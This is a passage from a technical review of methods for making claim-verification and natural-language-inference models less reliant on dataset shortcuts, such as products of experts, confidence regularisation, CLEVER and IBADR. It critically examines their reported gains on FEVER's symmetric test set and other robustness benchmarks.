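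Neither method removes the cue from the verifier's internal representation of the text. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a simple linear classifier to tell from that representation whether a FEVER claim contained a negation word. The classifier did this about as easily on verifiers debiased with a claim-only branch as on ordinarily trained ones, and more easily on some verifiers debiased in other ways. Debiasing changed how the verifier used the word to choose a label.

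A verifier arguably needs this information, because "played" and "did not play" require different labels for the same evidence. An earlier approach tried to remove it by training the model's sentence encoder so that a classifier given only the second sentence would fail. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' comparison, InferSent scored 66.3% on the hard SNLI subset when trained this way and 68.9% with ordinary training.

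### When the test removes the same bias

Both methods require the designer to know the bias before training. On FEVER, the team knew that labels could be predicted from claims alone, trained against a model given only the claims, and tested on pairs in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works against held-out attacks. The main tests on inference datasets had the same design. The bias-only model was given only the second sentence, and the hard subsets exclude examples whose labels can be predicted from that sentence alone.

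Debiasing improves results more when the bias-only model closely matches the bias in the test. Clark and colleagues showed this in question answering, using passages where an attacker had added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Ordinary training gave an F1 score of 42.5. A product of experts scored 44.4 when its bias-only model chose sentences by the distinctive words they shared with the question. It scored 47.2 when the team made that model ignore pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never repeated those from the question. More than half of the total gain therefore depended on knowing how the attacker had written the added sentences.

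In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) add the practical objection that someone has to analyse each new dataset to find its biases, and patterns nobody has noticed go uncorrected. Utama et al. and others later built methods that don't require anyone to identify the biases first.

### Several bias-only models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues respond to part of this objection by allowing any number of bias-only models. The joint product of experts multiplies all their probabilities with those of the main model. The joint focal loss calculates the weight from the average of the bias-only models' predictions. The team did not feed all the biased features into one bias-only model because they did not want it to learn relations between them.

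They tested the joint versions on MNLI with two biases. One bias-only model read only the second sentence, and the other measured how closely the second sentence matched the first in words and grammatical structure. The corresponding tests were a hard subset of MNLI and HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "the man hit a dog" and "the dog hit a man".

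| Bias-only model | Hard subset, product | HANS, product | Hard subset, focal | HANS, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.6% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Second sentence only | 79.2% | 60.4% | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Overlap between sentences | 77.9% | 66.3% | 77.7% | 69.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% | 69.1% |

BERT improved on both tests when trained against both bias-only models together. But training against one bias did little or nothing for the other, and BERT trained against cues in the second sentence scored slightly worse on HANS than after ordinary training. Claim verifiers may have the same problem, because the number of words a claim shares with its evidence also differs between FEVER's labels, and a branch that sees only the claim cannot represent that number. The team did not test a joint version on FEVER.

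Debiasing does not completely remove a bias even when the bias-only model is designed to capture it. In some HANS pairs, the second sentence is a continuous run of words from the first but does not follow from it. The bias-only model had a feature for exactly this pattern, yet BERT was right on just 14.6% of these pairs with the product of experts and 24.3% with the focal loss, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

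### Transfer to other datasets

The team also responded by testing on data with different biases. They trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other datasets, most for inference and one for recognising duplicate questions. With BERT, both methods beat ordinary training on 10 of the 12. The average gain on those 10 was 1.2 points for the focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on the science questions of SciTail.

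The two exceptions were the two versions of MNLI. Scores on them fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points with the product of experts. With the focal loss, the score fell by 0.8 points on one and did not change on the other. The team had expected no gain there because MNLI has much the same biases as SNLI, so the cues still help.

InferSent's results were more mixed. The focal loss and the product of experts both slightly lowered its accuracy on one version of MNLI. The focal loss also lowered it from 48.7% to 46.8% on the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The product of experts lowered it from 64.3% to 63.2% on SciTail and made no difference on a small pronoun dataset where every model scored close to chance.

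The results on the twelve target datasets are better evidence of general robustness than those on the symmetric set, but the gains are small and the test was not fully held out. For each dataset, the team tried seven strengths of debiasing with BERT and kept the one that did best on that dataset's development data, reasoning that datasets share SNLI's biases to different degrees. A designer facing an unknown attack has no such data, and choosing the best of seven settings could by itself account for some gains of under a point. None of the twelve datasets tests fact verification, and the team's only special test of its FEVER verifier was the symmetric set.

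Utama and colleagues ran a similar transfer test without adjusting anything for the target datasets. They trained BERT on MNLI with a related method that lowers the model's confidence on examples with word-overlap bias. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SICK, a set of simple sentence pairs, and by 1.4 on SciTail. It fell by 0.5 on RTE, a collection of older inference tests, and by 0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set.

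## Debiasing without naming the bias, and correcting at prediction time

The main drawbacks of a product of experts are that it requires knowing the bias in advance and loses useful training examples. Later methods address one or both of these. Confidence regularisation keeps every example but makes the verifier less sure about the biased ones. Weak-learner methods use a small or barely trained model to find the biased examples. CLEVER trains the verifier in the ordinary way and corrects its output at prediction time. IBADR adds generated examples that are hard to solve with cues.

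### Softer targets for biased examples

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted to raise accuracy on test sets without cues while keeping accuracy on ordinary data. Their method, confidence regularisation, starts by training BERT on FEVER in the usual way. This copy of BERT, the "teacher", then gives each training example a probability for every label. A small claim-only model measures how biased each example is, using its probability for the correct label, β. The method flattens the teacher's probabilities accordingly:

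$$s_k=\frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Here *t_k* is the teacher's probability for label *k* and *s_k* is the flattened one. A second copy of BERT, the final verifier, learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities. These equal the teacher's when β is 0 and approach one third for each label as β approaches 1.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. For a refuted claim with "did not", the claim-only model might give "refuted" a probability of 0.90. The target for "refuted" falls to 0.44, with 0.28 for each of the other labels. For a supported claim with "did not", the claim-only model might give "supported" a probability of only 0.05, and the target for "supported" stays at about 0.97. The verifier still learns that "refuted" is the most likely label for the first claim, whereas a product of experts would have removed most of that example's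 effect.

The correct labels affect the targets only through β. If the teacher mislabels an exception, β is low, so its wrong answer becomes the target almost unchanged.

The table gives the team's results on FEVER, averaged over five runs, for the original symmetric set and a later version of it.

| Training method | FEVER development set | Original symmetric set | Later symmetric set |
|---|---|---|---|
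| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Reweighting by phrases | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Confidence regularisation was the only one of these methods that improved accuracy on ordinary claims. Its advantage over phrase reweighting is slight, however, because reweighting lowered that accuracy by only 0.3 points and improved accuracy on both symmetric sets a little more than regularisation did.

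Some of the benefit may be unrelated to bias. In a test on inference data, BERT scored 61.1% on HANS after ordinary training, 64.4% when it learned from the teacher's unflattened probabilities, and 69.1% with the full method. Learning from those probabilities alone therefore produced about 3 of the 8 points gained. The team did not repeat this comparison on FEVER.

The method still needs a bias-only model aimed at a known bias, and it needs enough unbiased examples. On pairs of questions from Quora, the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most of the Quora targets became nearly uniform, and accuracy on duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

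### Weak learners in place of the claim-only model

In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues looked for biased examples without specifying the bias. They first gave some MNLI examples a digit that usually revealed the label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test example where the digit was correct and wrong on almost every one where it was misleading. A barely trained model can therefore show which examples contain an easy cue.

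They trained a copy of BERT for several passes on a random sample of at most 2,000 examples. They chose the sample size and number of passes so that, on the remaining training examples, this shallow model was right 60% to 70% of the time and highly confident more than 90% of the time. They then used its predictions in place of the bias-only model's in three existing methods: a product of experts, confidence regularisation, and the weighting scheme that Clark and colleagues had tested.

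On FEVER's symmetric test, BERT scored 63.1% after ordinary training, 65.3% with the product of experts, 65.6% with the weighting scheme and 66.1% with confidence regularisation. Versions that target claim-only cues had published scores of 66.2% to 66.5%, so the shallow model did nearly as well without information about those cues. The comparison is rough because the published scores come from other papers.

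A shallow model can mark many examples as biased, which leaves the verifier less to learn from. The team therefore gradually flattened the shallow model's predictions during training, so that the marked examples regained some influence. With the product of experts, this raised accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by 0.5 points. On the Quora data, flattening the predictions completely by the end of training brought back the old reliance on cues.

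The better evidence for this approach is the team's transfer test on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation aimed at word overlap had given mixed results on these datasets, but using the shallow model instead raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The team did not run a similar test on claim verification.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the helper model rather than its training data. They trained TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, on the full dataset. They then froze it and used it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. BERT's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric set but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on ordinary claims. Adding the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.3 brought accuracy on ordinary claims back up to 85.3% but reduced it to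 57.9% on the symmetric set.

To see which cues the small model had learned, the team examined 1,000 MNLI examples that the model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of those contained a negation. It had predicted "entailment" for another 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared at least five words. Both patterns are known biases of the dataset, and nobody had identified them for the model.

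Weak-learner methods assume that misleading cues are easy to learn and that the real task is hard, but neither is always true. A verifier can also bypass the evidence by using facts memorised in pretraining. A weak learner as small as TinyBERT probably stores few of these facts, so it would not flag the examples that a verifier can solve from memory. Other examples are easy because the evidence repeats the claim. TinyBERT receives the evidence and scored 69.4% on ordinary FEVER claims, so it may have learned some valid comparisons, and the method would then discourage the verifier from learning them.

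The helper's size matters a great deal. When the team used a helper with 41 million parameters on MNLI, it solved so many examples that it left the main model little to learn from but the exceptions. The main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, but 3% on those where it is a reliable sign and 28% on ordinary MNLI.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran the TinyBERT method and compared it with a claim-only helper. With the ordinary loss included, the verifier scored 62.6% on the symmetric set with TinyBERT as the helper and 65.2% with a claim-only BERT. Knowing the bias helped by 2.6 points on a test designed around that bias, although the claim-only helper was a much larger model.

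They also questioned the idea that an example is biased whenever the helper gets it right, because the verifier may reach the same answer in another way. Their method measures how strongly each word of the claim influences the two models. Training uses mainly the product-of-experts loss when the influential words are similar, and mainly the ordinary loss when they differ. This raised the symmetric score to 67.0%, with 85.5% on ordinary claims.

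*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a separate helper by building the bias model from the main model's shallow representations and training both together. This method also relies on cues being simpler than the task.

### Subtracting the claim's influence

CLEVER, the counterfactual method of Xu and colleagues, corrects the verifier's output at prediction time. It trains the verifier, a BERT model, on claims with evidence and separately trains a second BERT on claims alone, each with an ordinary loss. To label a new claim, it subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities from the verifier's and chooses the label with the highest result.

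One of their examples is a claim that electrocution is an optional form of execution in Alabama, Florida, South Carolina and Virginia. The evidence lists Idaho instead of Virginia, so the expected label is "refuted". The verifier gives "supported" 0.89 and "refuted" 0.11, while the claim-only model gives 0.98 and 0.02. Subtracting the claim-only scores from the verifier's leaves −0.09 for "supported" and +0.09 for "refuted", which changes the prediction to the correct label.

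The experiments use only these two labels, which makes the rule simple. Let *p* be the verifier's probability for "supported" and *q* the claim-only model's. The results of the subtraction are

$$p-q \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)-(1-q)=q-p$$

The final label is therefore "supported" exactly when *p* is greater than *q*, meaning the evidence made "supported" more likely. This suits the symmetric set well because the claim-only probability is the same each time a claim appears, so the evidence only has to move the verifier's probability in the right direction.

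The same rule can also make a correct answer wrong. If the evidence clearly supports a claim and the verifier gives "supported" 0.95, but the claim-only model gives it 0.98, the final label is "refuted". The paper mentions a coefficient controlling the strength of the subtraction, which could reduce this problem, but the printed formula omits it.

CLEVER assumes that the claim's influence can be separated from what the verifier learns by comparing claim and evidence, and that subtraction removes the right amount. The two models are trained independently, so nothing ensures that the verifier relies on a cue as much as the claim-only model does. Xu and colleagues found errors on some claims without obvious cues, such as one that Scandinavia includes Svalbard and Jan Mayen, where the subtraction removed useful information about the claim. Their causal diagram also leaves out direct influence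 of the evidence on the label, because they saw no obvious bias there. CLEVER therefore cannot correct the evidence shortcuts that Qiu and colleagues later found, such as a fixed placeholder.

The team tested CLEVER on the symmetric set, on an adversarial set of 766 claims, and on a "hard" set of development examples that a claim-only model gets wrong.

| Method | Symmetric set | Hard set | Adversarial set |
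|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72.1% | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 76.4% | 80.5% | 67.2% |
| CrossAug, which adds contrastive examples | 78.9% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| CLEVER | 84.7% | 90.2% | 68.3% |

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* reports that CLEVER beats CrossAug and several versions of the product of experts by at least 5.85 points. This is correct for the symmetric set, where CLEVER leads CrossAug by that amount. The survey also reports a gain of around 10 points over BERT on adversarial claims, but the CLEVER paper's figure of 10.35% is relative to BERT's score and corresponds to a gain of 6.4 points.

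The adversarial claims are the best of these tests for judging general robustness, and on them CLEVER beat the product of experts by only 1.1 points. Scores varied between runs by 0.9 points for CLEVER and 1.7 for the product of experts, so the difference may be due to chance.

The result on the hard set does little to show whether the verifier uses evidence. The set consists of examples the claim-only model got wrong, so with two labels, reversing that model's answers would score 100%, and subtraction pushes predictions in that direction. The hard set contains 3,317 of the 16,664 development examples. On the other 80%, the claim-only model is right, and subtraction pushes the verifier away from the correct answer.

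Xu and colleagues do not report CLEVER's accuracy on the full development set, but Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) do in *Causal Walk*. They reran CLEVER with two labels, and it scored 78.7% on ordinary FEVER claims, compared with 82.1% for plain BERT. On adversarial claims, it scored 59.9% to BERT's 59.1%, a much smaller gain than in the original paper. Their training settings differed from the original paper's, and they were promoting a competing method, which bases the label on a path through several evidence sentences.

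They also used GPT-4 to build a symmetric test from political claims that need several pieces of evidence. CLEVER scored 52.1% on it, even with an encoder designed to connect evidence sentences. A similar model without debiasing scored 51.2%, and guessing would give about 50%, so subtracting the claim's influence did not enable the model to combine evidence.

### Rebuilding the dataset in rounds

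Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, changed the training data instead of the loss or the output. They start by training a shallow model, in this case a version of GPT-2, on 500 FEVER examples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The shallow model scores every example in the training pool by its probability for the correct label. The team sorts the examples by this score into five equal groups, from least to most biased, and gives each group a marker.
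2. A second GPT-2 model learns to write claim-evidence pairs from a marker and a label.
3. The team gives this generator a marker for low bias and a random label, and it writes new pairs.
4. A filter removes pairs on which a model has low confidence, and the rest join the pool.

After five rounds, the pool had grown from 243,000 examples to 607,000, and the team trained BERT on all of them.

At first the team always asked for the least biased group, and the generator introduced a new cue: in many pairs, one text was the other with "not" added. To get more variety, the team chose at random between the markers for low bias and retrained the shallow model each round on a sample that included new pairs. On MNLI, leaving out both changes lowered accuracy on HANS from 71.7% to 67.8%.

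On FEVER, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 70.0% on the original symmetric set, and from 63.8% to 72.6% on its later version. Accuracy on ordinary claims also rose, from 87.1% to 89.6%. Adding a product of experts raised accuracy on the original symmetric set to 71.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by 0.4 points.

Like the weak-learner methods, IBADR assumes that cues are easy to learn. It also assumes that the generator's labels are right, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can survive the filter. The filter may also discard correct examples of the most difficult kinds, because it favours pairs that a model can already label confidently.

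The extra training examples alone could explain the gain in ordinary accuracy, but the bias markers mattered for resistance to the bias that HANS tests. When the team generated MNLI examples without the markers, ordinary accuracy was almost the same as with the full method, but the HANS score was 63.1% instead of 71.7%. The MNLI-trained model also improved on all seven parts of a benchmark covering several inference biases, by about 5 points on average. For FEVER, the team tested only the two symmetric sets, so the large gain there does not show how the verifier would handle a held-out attack.

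### The cost on ordinary claims

The table shows how each method changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training in the same experiment. CLEVER's experiments used two labels and the others used three, so its changes are not directly comparable with theirs.

| Method and experiment | Ordinary FEVER claims | Original symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues | +0.6 | +2.6 |
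| TinyBERT helper, *Learning from others' mistakes* | −3.6 | +4.8 |
| TinyBERT helper, Modarressi and colleagues | −5.1 | +6.2 |
| TinyBERT helper with ordinary loss, *Learning from others' mistakes* | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| TinyBERT helper with ordinary loss, Modarressi and colleagues | +0.1 | +6.0 |
| CLEVER, Xu and colleagues | not reported | +12.7 |
| CLEVER, Zhang and colleagues | −3.5 | not tested |
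| IBADR, Wang and colleagues | +2.6 | +13.5 |

Scores on ordinary claims fell most when a method suppressed answers that cues made easy. They barely fell when training kept some of the standard loss, and in IBADR's case new training examples more than made up for the drop. Confidence regularisation may lower these scores more than its own paper suggests. Wang and colleagues list 85.3% for it, a figure taken from an earlier study, beside 87.1% for their plain BERT.

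### Verifiers built on large language models

The FEVER results for all four methods come from BERT, a small model by current standards. None of the studies cited here, including those from 2025 and 2026, applies any of the four to a verifier built on a large language model. IBADR comes closest, but it used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA only to generate training examples for MNLI.

*Causal Prompting* (2024) addresses bias in large language models through prompting, including for fact verification. Its prompt gives the model a claim, evidence and a draft of the reasoning, plus an example of a flawed draft and its correction. The model has to improve the draft before choosing "supported" or "refuted". The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* found defences for only 13 of 53 known attacks on fact-checking systems and calls for more tests of systems built on large language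 models.

CLEVER would be harder to apply to such a model because large models memorise many facts in pretraining. For a well-known true claim, the model's probability for "supported" may already be close to 1 before it reads the evidence. Good evidence could then raise that probability very little, and a small drop would be enough for full subtraction to label the claim "refuted".

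## What gains on the symmetric test set do and do not show

Most of the evidence for reweighting and debiasing comes from the symmetric set. Some of the gains on it are small enough to be due to chance, and their size depends on which pairs a team scored and how it trained its baseline. Even a real gain does not show what the verifier relies on instead of the cues.

### The size of the set

The first version has 717 generated pairs. If a verifier's true accuracy on such pairs is 60%, its score on a random sample of 717 has a standard error of

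$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{717}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples would give a score within 3.6 points of the true value. The gains that Schuster and colleagues first reported for reweighting, 3.3 points for BERT and 3.4 for ESIM, are smaller than that margin.

This comparison is too strict, because the ordinary and reweighted verifiers answered the same pairs, and a pair that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the gain depends on how many answers changed. With reweighting, BERT got about 24 more pairs right. If reweighting corrected 34 answers and spoiled 10, the standard error is √44, or 6.6 pairs, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it corrected 84 and spoiled 60, the standard error is √144, or 12 pairs, and the result is borderline. Schuster and colleagues give only the accuracies, which fit either case. In the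 experiment by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the product of experts got 70 more pairs right. Even if the two verifiers had disagreed on all 717 pairs, the standard error would be only 27 pairs, so the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain that gain.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but the three pairs generated from each of the 239 originals share sentences. If a verifier always got all three right or all three wrong, the set would hold only as much information as 239 independent pairs, and the margin of error at 60% accuracy would grow from 3.6 to 6.2 points.

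The grouping also changes what counts as a bad score. Suppose a verifier ignores the evidence and gives an original claim its original label. It will be wrong when that claim appears with the new evidence, and right on one of the two pairs containing the new claim, so it gets one of the three generated pairs right. A verifier that followed only the claim's wording could therefore score as low as 33% on the generated pairs, or 38% if it labelled 86% of the originals correctly. Ordinary BERT scored 58%, well above that, so it was probably using the evidence on many pairs before debiasing.

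Schuster and colleagues chose original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, because they wanted to measure the drop on the generated pairs, not to make the test as hard as possible for the leading system. The set therefore leaves out original pairs that NSMN mislabelled, and a gain on it is weak evidence of improvement on such claims.

### Differences between training runs

Retraining a verifier with a different random seed also changes its score. In the notes to their code, Schuster and colleagues warn that scores on this small set vary between runs and between machines, and recommend comparing averages over five runs. The table shows gains over ordinary BERT from experiments with repeated runs. The margins are 95% intervals calculated from each team's published standard deviations, and they cover only the variation between runs.

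| Method and experiment | Runs | Gain in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Schuster and colleagues | 5 | 4.2 | ±2.1 |
| Reweighting, Utama and colleagues | 5 | 3.8 | ±1.6 |
| Confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues | 5 | 2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Confidence regularisation, Mendelson and Belinkov | 5 | 0.2 | ±2.9 |
| Product of experts, Utama and colleagues | 5 | 3.8 | ±1.9 |
| Product of experts, Mendelson and Belinkov | 5 | 5.9 | ±2.7 |
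| Product of experts with TinyBERT, *Learning from others' mistakes* | 6 | 4.8 | ±3.5 |

All but one of the gains are larger than their margins, so variation between runs does not explain those gains. The exception comes from Mendelson and Belinkov, who did not repeat the original method exactly. They identified the biased examples with a model trained on a small sample of the data, while Utama and colleagues used a claim-only model.

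The 9.8-point gain for the product of experts apparently comes from a single run and looks less typical. The repeated runs suggest that the method usually gains closer to 4 to 6 points.

A single run can overstate or understate a verifier's accuracy. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the verifiers trained with TinyBERT had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs, more than twice that of ordinary BERT, so one run could easily have scored 57% or 63%. Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of accuracy on the test pairs, but it does not reduce the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same pairs.

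### Why scores from different papers do not match

Papers that used the first version report scores for ordinary BERT ranging from 55.1% to 58.8%. That 3.7-point range is wider than the original gain from reweighting.

Schuster and colleagues later released a second version with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. Utama and colleagues' BERT scored 57.9% on the first version and 64.4% on the second. One likely reason for the higher score is that the second version includes the original FEVER pairs. The number of test pairs is divisible by four but not by three, which is consistent with each original being included alongside its three generated pairs. The originals are ordinary FEVER examples, which BERT usually gets right. A verifier that scored 57.9% on generated pairs and 86% on originals would score 64.9% on complete groups, close to the 64.4% that Utama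 and colleagues found.

The originals may not be the whole explanation. In their experiment with rewritten evidence, Shah, Schuster and Barzilay tested on 534 pairs, exactly three quarters of 712, so they probably left the originals out. Their ordinary BERT still scored 66.1%.

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos report 74.8% for ordinary BERT on the test half of the symmetric set's second version, 10 points more than Utama and colleagues report. A difference in training data may explain the gap. For claims labelled "not enough information", Schuster and colleagues used evidence sentences retrieved by NSMN's search, while Thorne and Vlachos picked random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim. A verifier trained on random sentences may be less likely to give that label when the evidence is clearly relevant, and the label is always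 wrong on the symmetric set.

A debiased verifier's score is informative only alongside a baseline from the same experiment, because comparing scores across papers can produce misleading rankings. Thorne and Vlachos's ESIM, an older and weaker model that had not been debiased, scored 68.4%, while BERT debiased with a product of experts scored 66.3%.

*Learning from others' mistakes* quotes 84.46% as the accuracy of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts on ordinary claims. Their 2020 paper and an early version of it, Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson (2019), *Simple but Effective Techniques to Reduce Dataset Biases*, both give 86.46%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since the table that quotes it also presents Schuster and colleagues' untreated baseline as a debiased result. But the publisher's site lists a second version of the 2020 paper, so the figure may have been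 corrected later. Ordinary training scored 85.99%, so debiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by 1.5 points if the lower figure is correct, and did not lower it if the higher one is.

### Choosing settings with the test set

The first version of the symmetric test set had no development half, so teams could tune their methods to it only by using the test pairs. Several teams avoided this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues left the exponent of the focal loss at 2. Utama and colleagues kept the default setting for one of their comparison methods because they had no suitable data for tuning it. Mendelson and Belinkov chose new settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data. Thorne and Vlachos tried about 30 settings for the focal loss but did not report which data they used to choose among them.

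Choosing a setting by its test score can produce an apparent gain even when no setting is better than the others. Suppose 30 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 30 will score about 3 points above the average, and even with only five settings, the best will score about 1.7 points above it.

An experiment on inference data gives a sense of how much choosing settings on the test set can raise a score, though it is only indirect evidence about claim verifiers. With the default exponent of 2, the focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS, which tests for word-overlap bias. For a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, who had selected models on the test set, Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson report trying five exponents and keeping the best. An exponent of 3 raised the score to 72.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI data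 fell by 1.2 points. Some of the improvement may be real, since a larger exponent debiases more strongly, but a designer without the test set would not have known to choose 3.

Outside fact verification, *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) also reports that bias mitigation techniques are highly sensitive to the tuning distribution, the mix of data on which researchers choose the settings. The second symmetric set includes a development half, so a team can avoid the statistical problem of tuning on the test examples. But both halves were built the same way, so after tuning on one, testing on the other no longer counts as a held-out attack.

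### What debiased verifiers still encode

A higher score on the symmetric test set shows that the verifier's answers changed, but it doesn't show what the verifier learned. Mendelson and Belinkov examined the internal representations of models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, so part of their evidence is directly about claim verifiers.

A linear classifier looked for negation words in FEVER claims. Its compression score is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers with pure guessing, divided by the number needed if the classifier learns from the answers already sent. A higher score means that the classifier can extract the information more easily.

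| Model | Compression score | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.37 | not tested |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.64 | not tested |
| Ordinary FEVER training | 2.97 | 56.0% |
| Product of experts, claim-only model | 3.00 | 61.9% |
| Focal loss, claim-only model | 3.04 | 62.1% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 3.31 | 62.2% |

Ordinary training on FEVER accounts for most of the increase in compression score over pretrained BERT. Debiasing with a claim-only model added only 0.03 or 0.07, which is within the variation between runs, so Mendelson and Belinkov's conclusion that debiasing makes a bias more accessible is well supported on FEVER for only some of the methods. Across seven FEVER models, the correlation between the compression score and the gain on the symmetric set was 0.29, which is too weak to support much of a conclusion with so few models.

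Their MNLI models provide indirect evidence on whether debiasing teaches a model more about language. The two researchers tested the models' representations for nine other properties, including verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Debiased models differed very little from ordinary ones, so better scores on bias tests did not come with a noticeably richer representation of grammar.

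### Switching to another cue

A model's representations may contain information that has no effect on its answers. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore studied models' behaviour in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* They built six datasets, three of paired number sequences and three of paired English sentences. None involves fact verification, so the results are indirect evidence about claim verifiers.

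Each dataset contained two misleading cues. The researchers debiased BERT against one and treated the other as if nobody had noticed it. In one task, the model had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The targeted cue was a change of "hate" to "like" or "love". The hidden cue was whether both sentences opened with the same added phrase, such as "What we think".

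The table shows results before and after training with a product of experts. A reliance score of 0.5 means the model's answers are unrelated to the cue, and 1 means they always follow it. The last column gives accuracy on test data with neither cue, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Task | Reliance on targeted cue | Reliance on hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
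| Compare sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Check divisibility | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Pronouns requiring common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

The model relied more on the hidden cue in all six tasks, and its accuracy without cues rose by more than a point in only one. A test aimed only at the targeted cue would have shown success in all six. Reweighting examples with a bias-only model had similar effects. Confidence regularisation was less prone to this problem and lowered reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks.

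Ravichander and colleagues also trained on versions with no hidden cue. The product of experts raised accuracy at comparing first numbers from 86.7% to 95.2%, so debiasing can help a model learn a task it is capable of learning. Removing the shortcut did not enable the model to learn the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The same switch could happen on FEVER, where word overlap between claim and evidence is a second cue. A verifier that switched from relying on "did not" to relying on word overlap could improve on the symmetric set without learning to compare facts.

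### Tests on other kinds of attack

Held-out attacks could distinguish between these explanations, but few teams ran them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their FEVER verifiers only on ordinary claims and the symmetric set. So did Mendelson and Belinkov, *Learning from others' mistakes*, and Utama and colleagues when they introduced confidence regularisation.

The closest thing to a held-out test is the adversarial set of claims written to fool FEVER-trained models, which Lee, Xu, Zhang and their colleagues used in their comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the product of experts gained 4.3 points on the symmetric set and 5.3 on the adversarial one. This is the best sign so far that training against claim-only cues also helps with other attacks. However, the result comes from one team and from verifiers with only two labels. A score near 62% on 766 claims also has a sampling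 margin of error of about 3.4 points.

Scores for other methods show that the symmetric set predicts adversarial results poorly. In the same experiment, CrossAug gained 6.8 points on the symmetric set and lost 0.2 on the adversarial set. CLEVER and reweighting gained on both sets in that experiment, but in other teams' experiments they gained less than a point on the adversarial set.

Whether debiased verifiers resist universal triggers is still unknown. The trigger claims would be a useful test because they do not come from a list of known cues, but with just 186 claims, the test could reliably detect only a large improvement.

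## Fine-tuning on a small set of attack examples

Reweighting and most debiasing methods change what a verifier learns from its original training data. In adversarial fine-tuning, developers instead train an existing verifier further on attack examples with correct labels. When there are only a few hundred examples, researchers call the method inoculation, because a small dose of the attack is meant to protect the model like a vaccine.

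### What inoculation can reveal

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed the method to diagnose models' failures, not to fix them. They took models trained on ordinary data and continued training on up to 1,000 attack examples, stopping once accuracy on ordinary development data had not improved for five passes. They then tested each model on new attack examples and ordinary ones, and distinguished three outcomes.

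| Scores after fine-tuning | Interpretation | Attacks with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The attack score rises to about the level of the ordinary score, which holds steady | The original training data lacked such cases | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model cannot adapt to the attack | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The ordinary score falls | The attack data conflict with the original data, for example in their labels or cues | Numerical reasoning, misleading sentences in question answering |

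The negation attack added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of an inference pair. Fine-tuning ESIM on only 100 of these examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its ordinary and attack scores. But the added phrase never varied, so ESIM could have learned to ignore it without getting better at negation.

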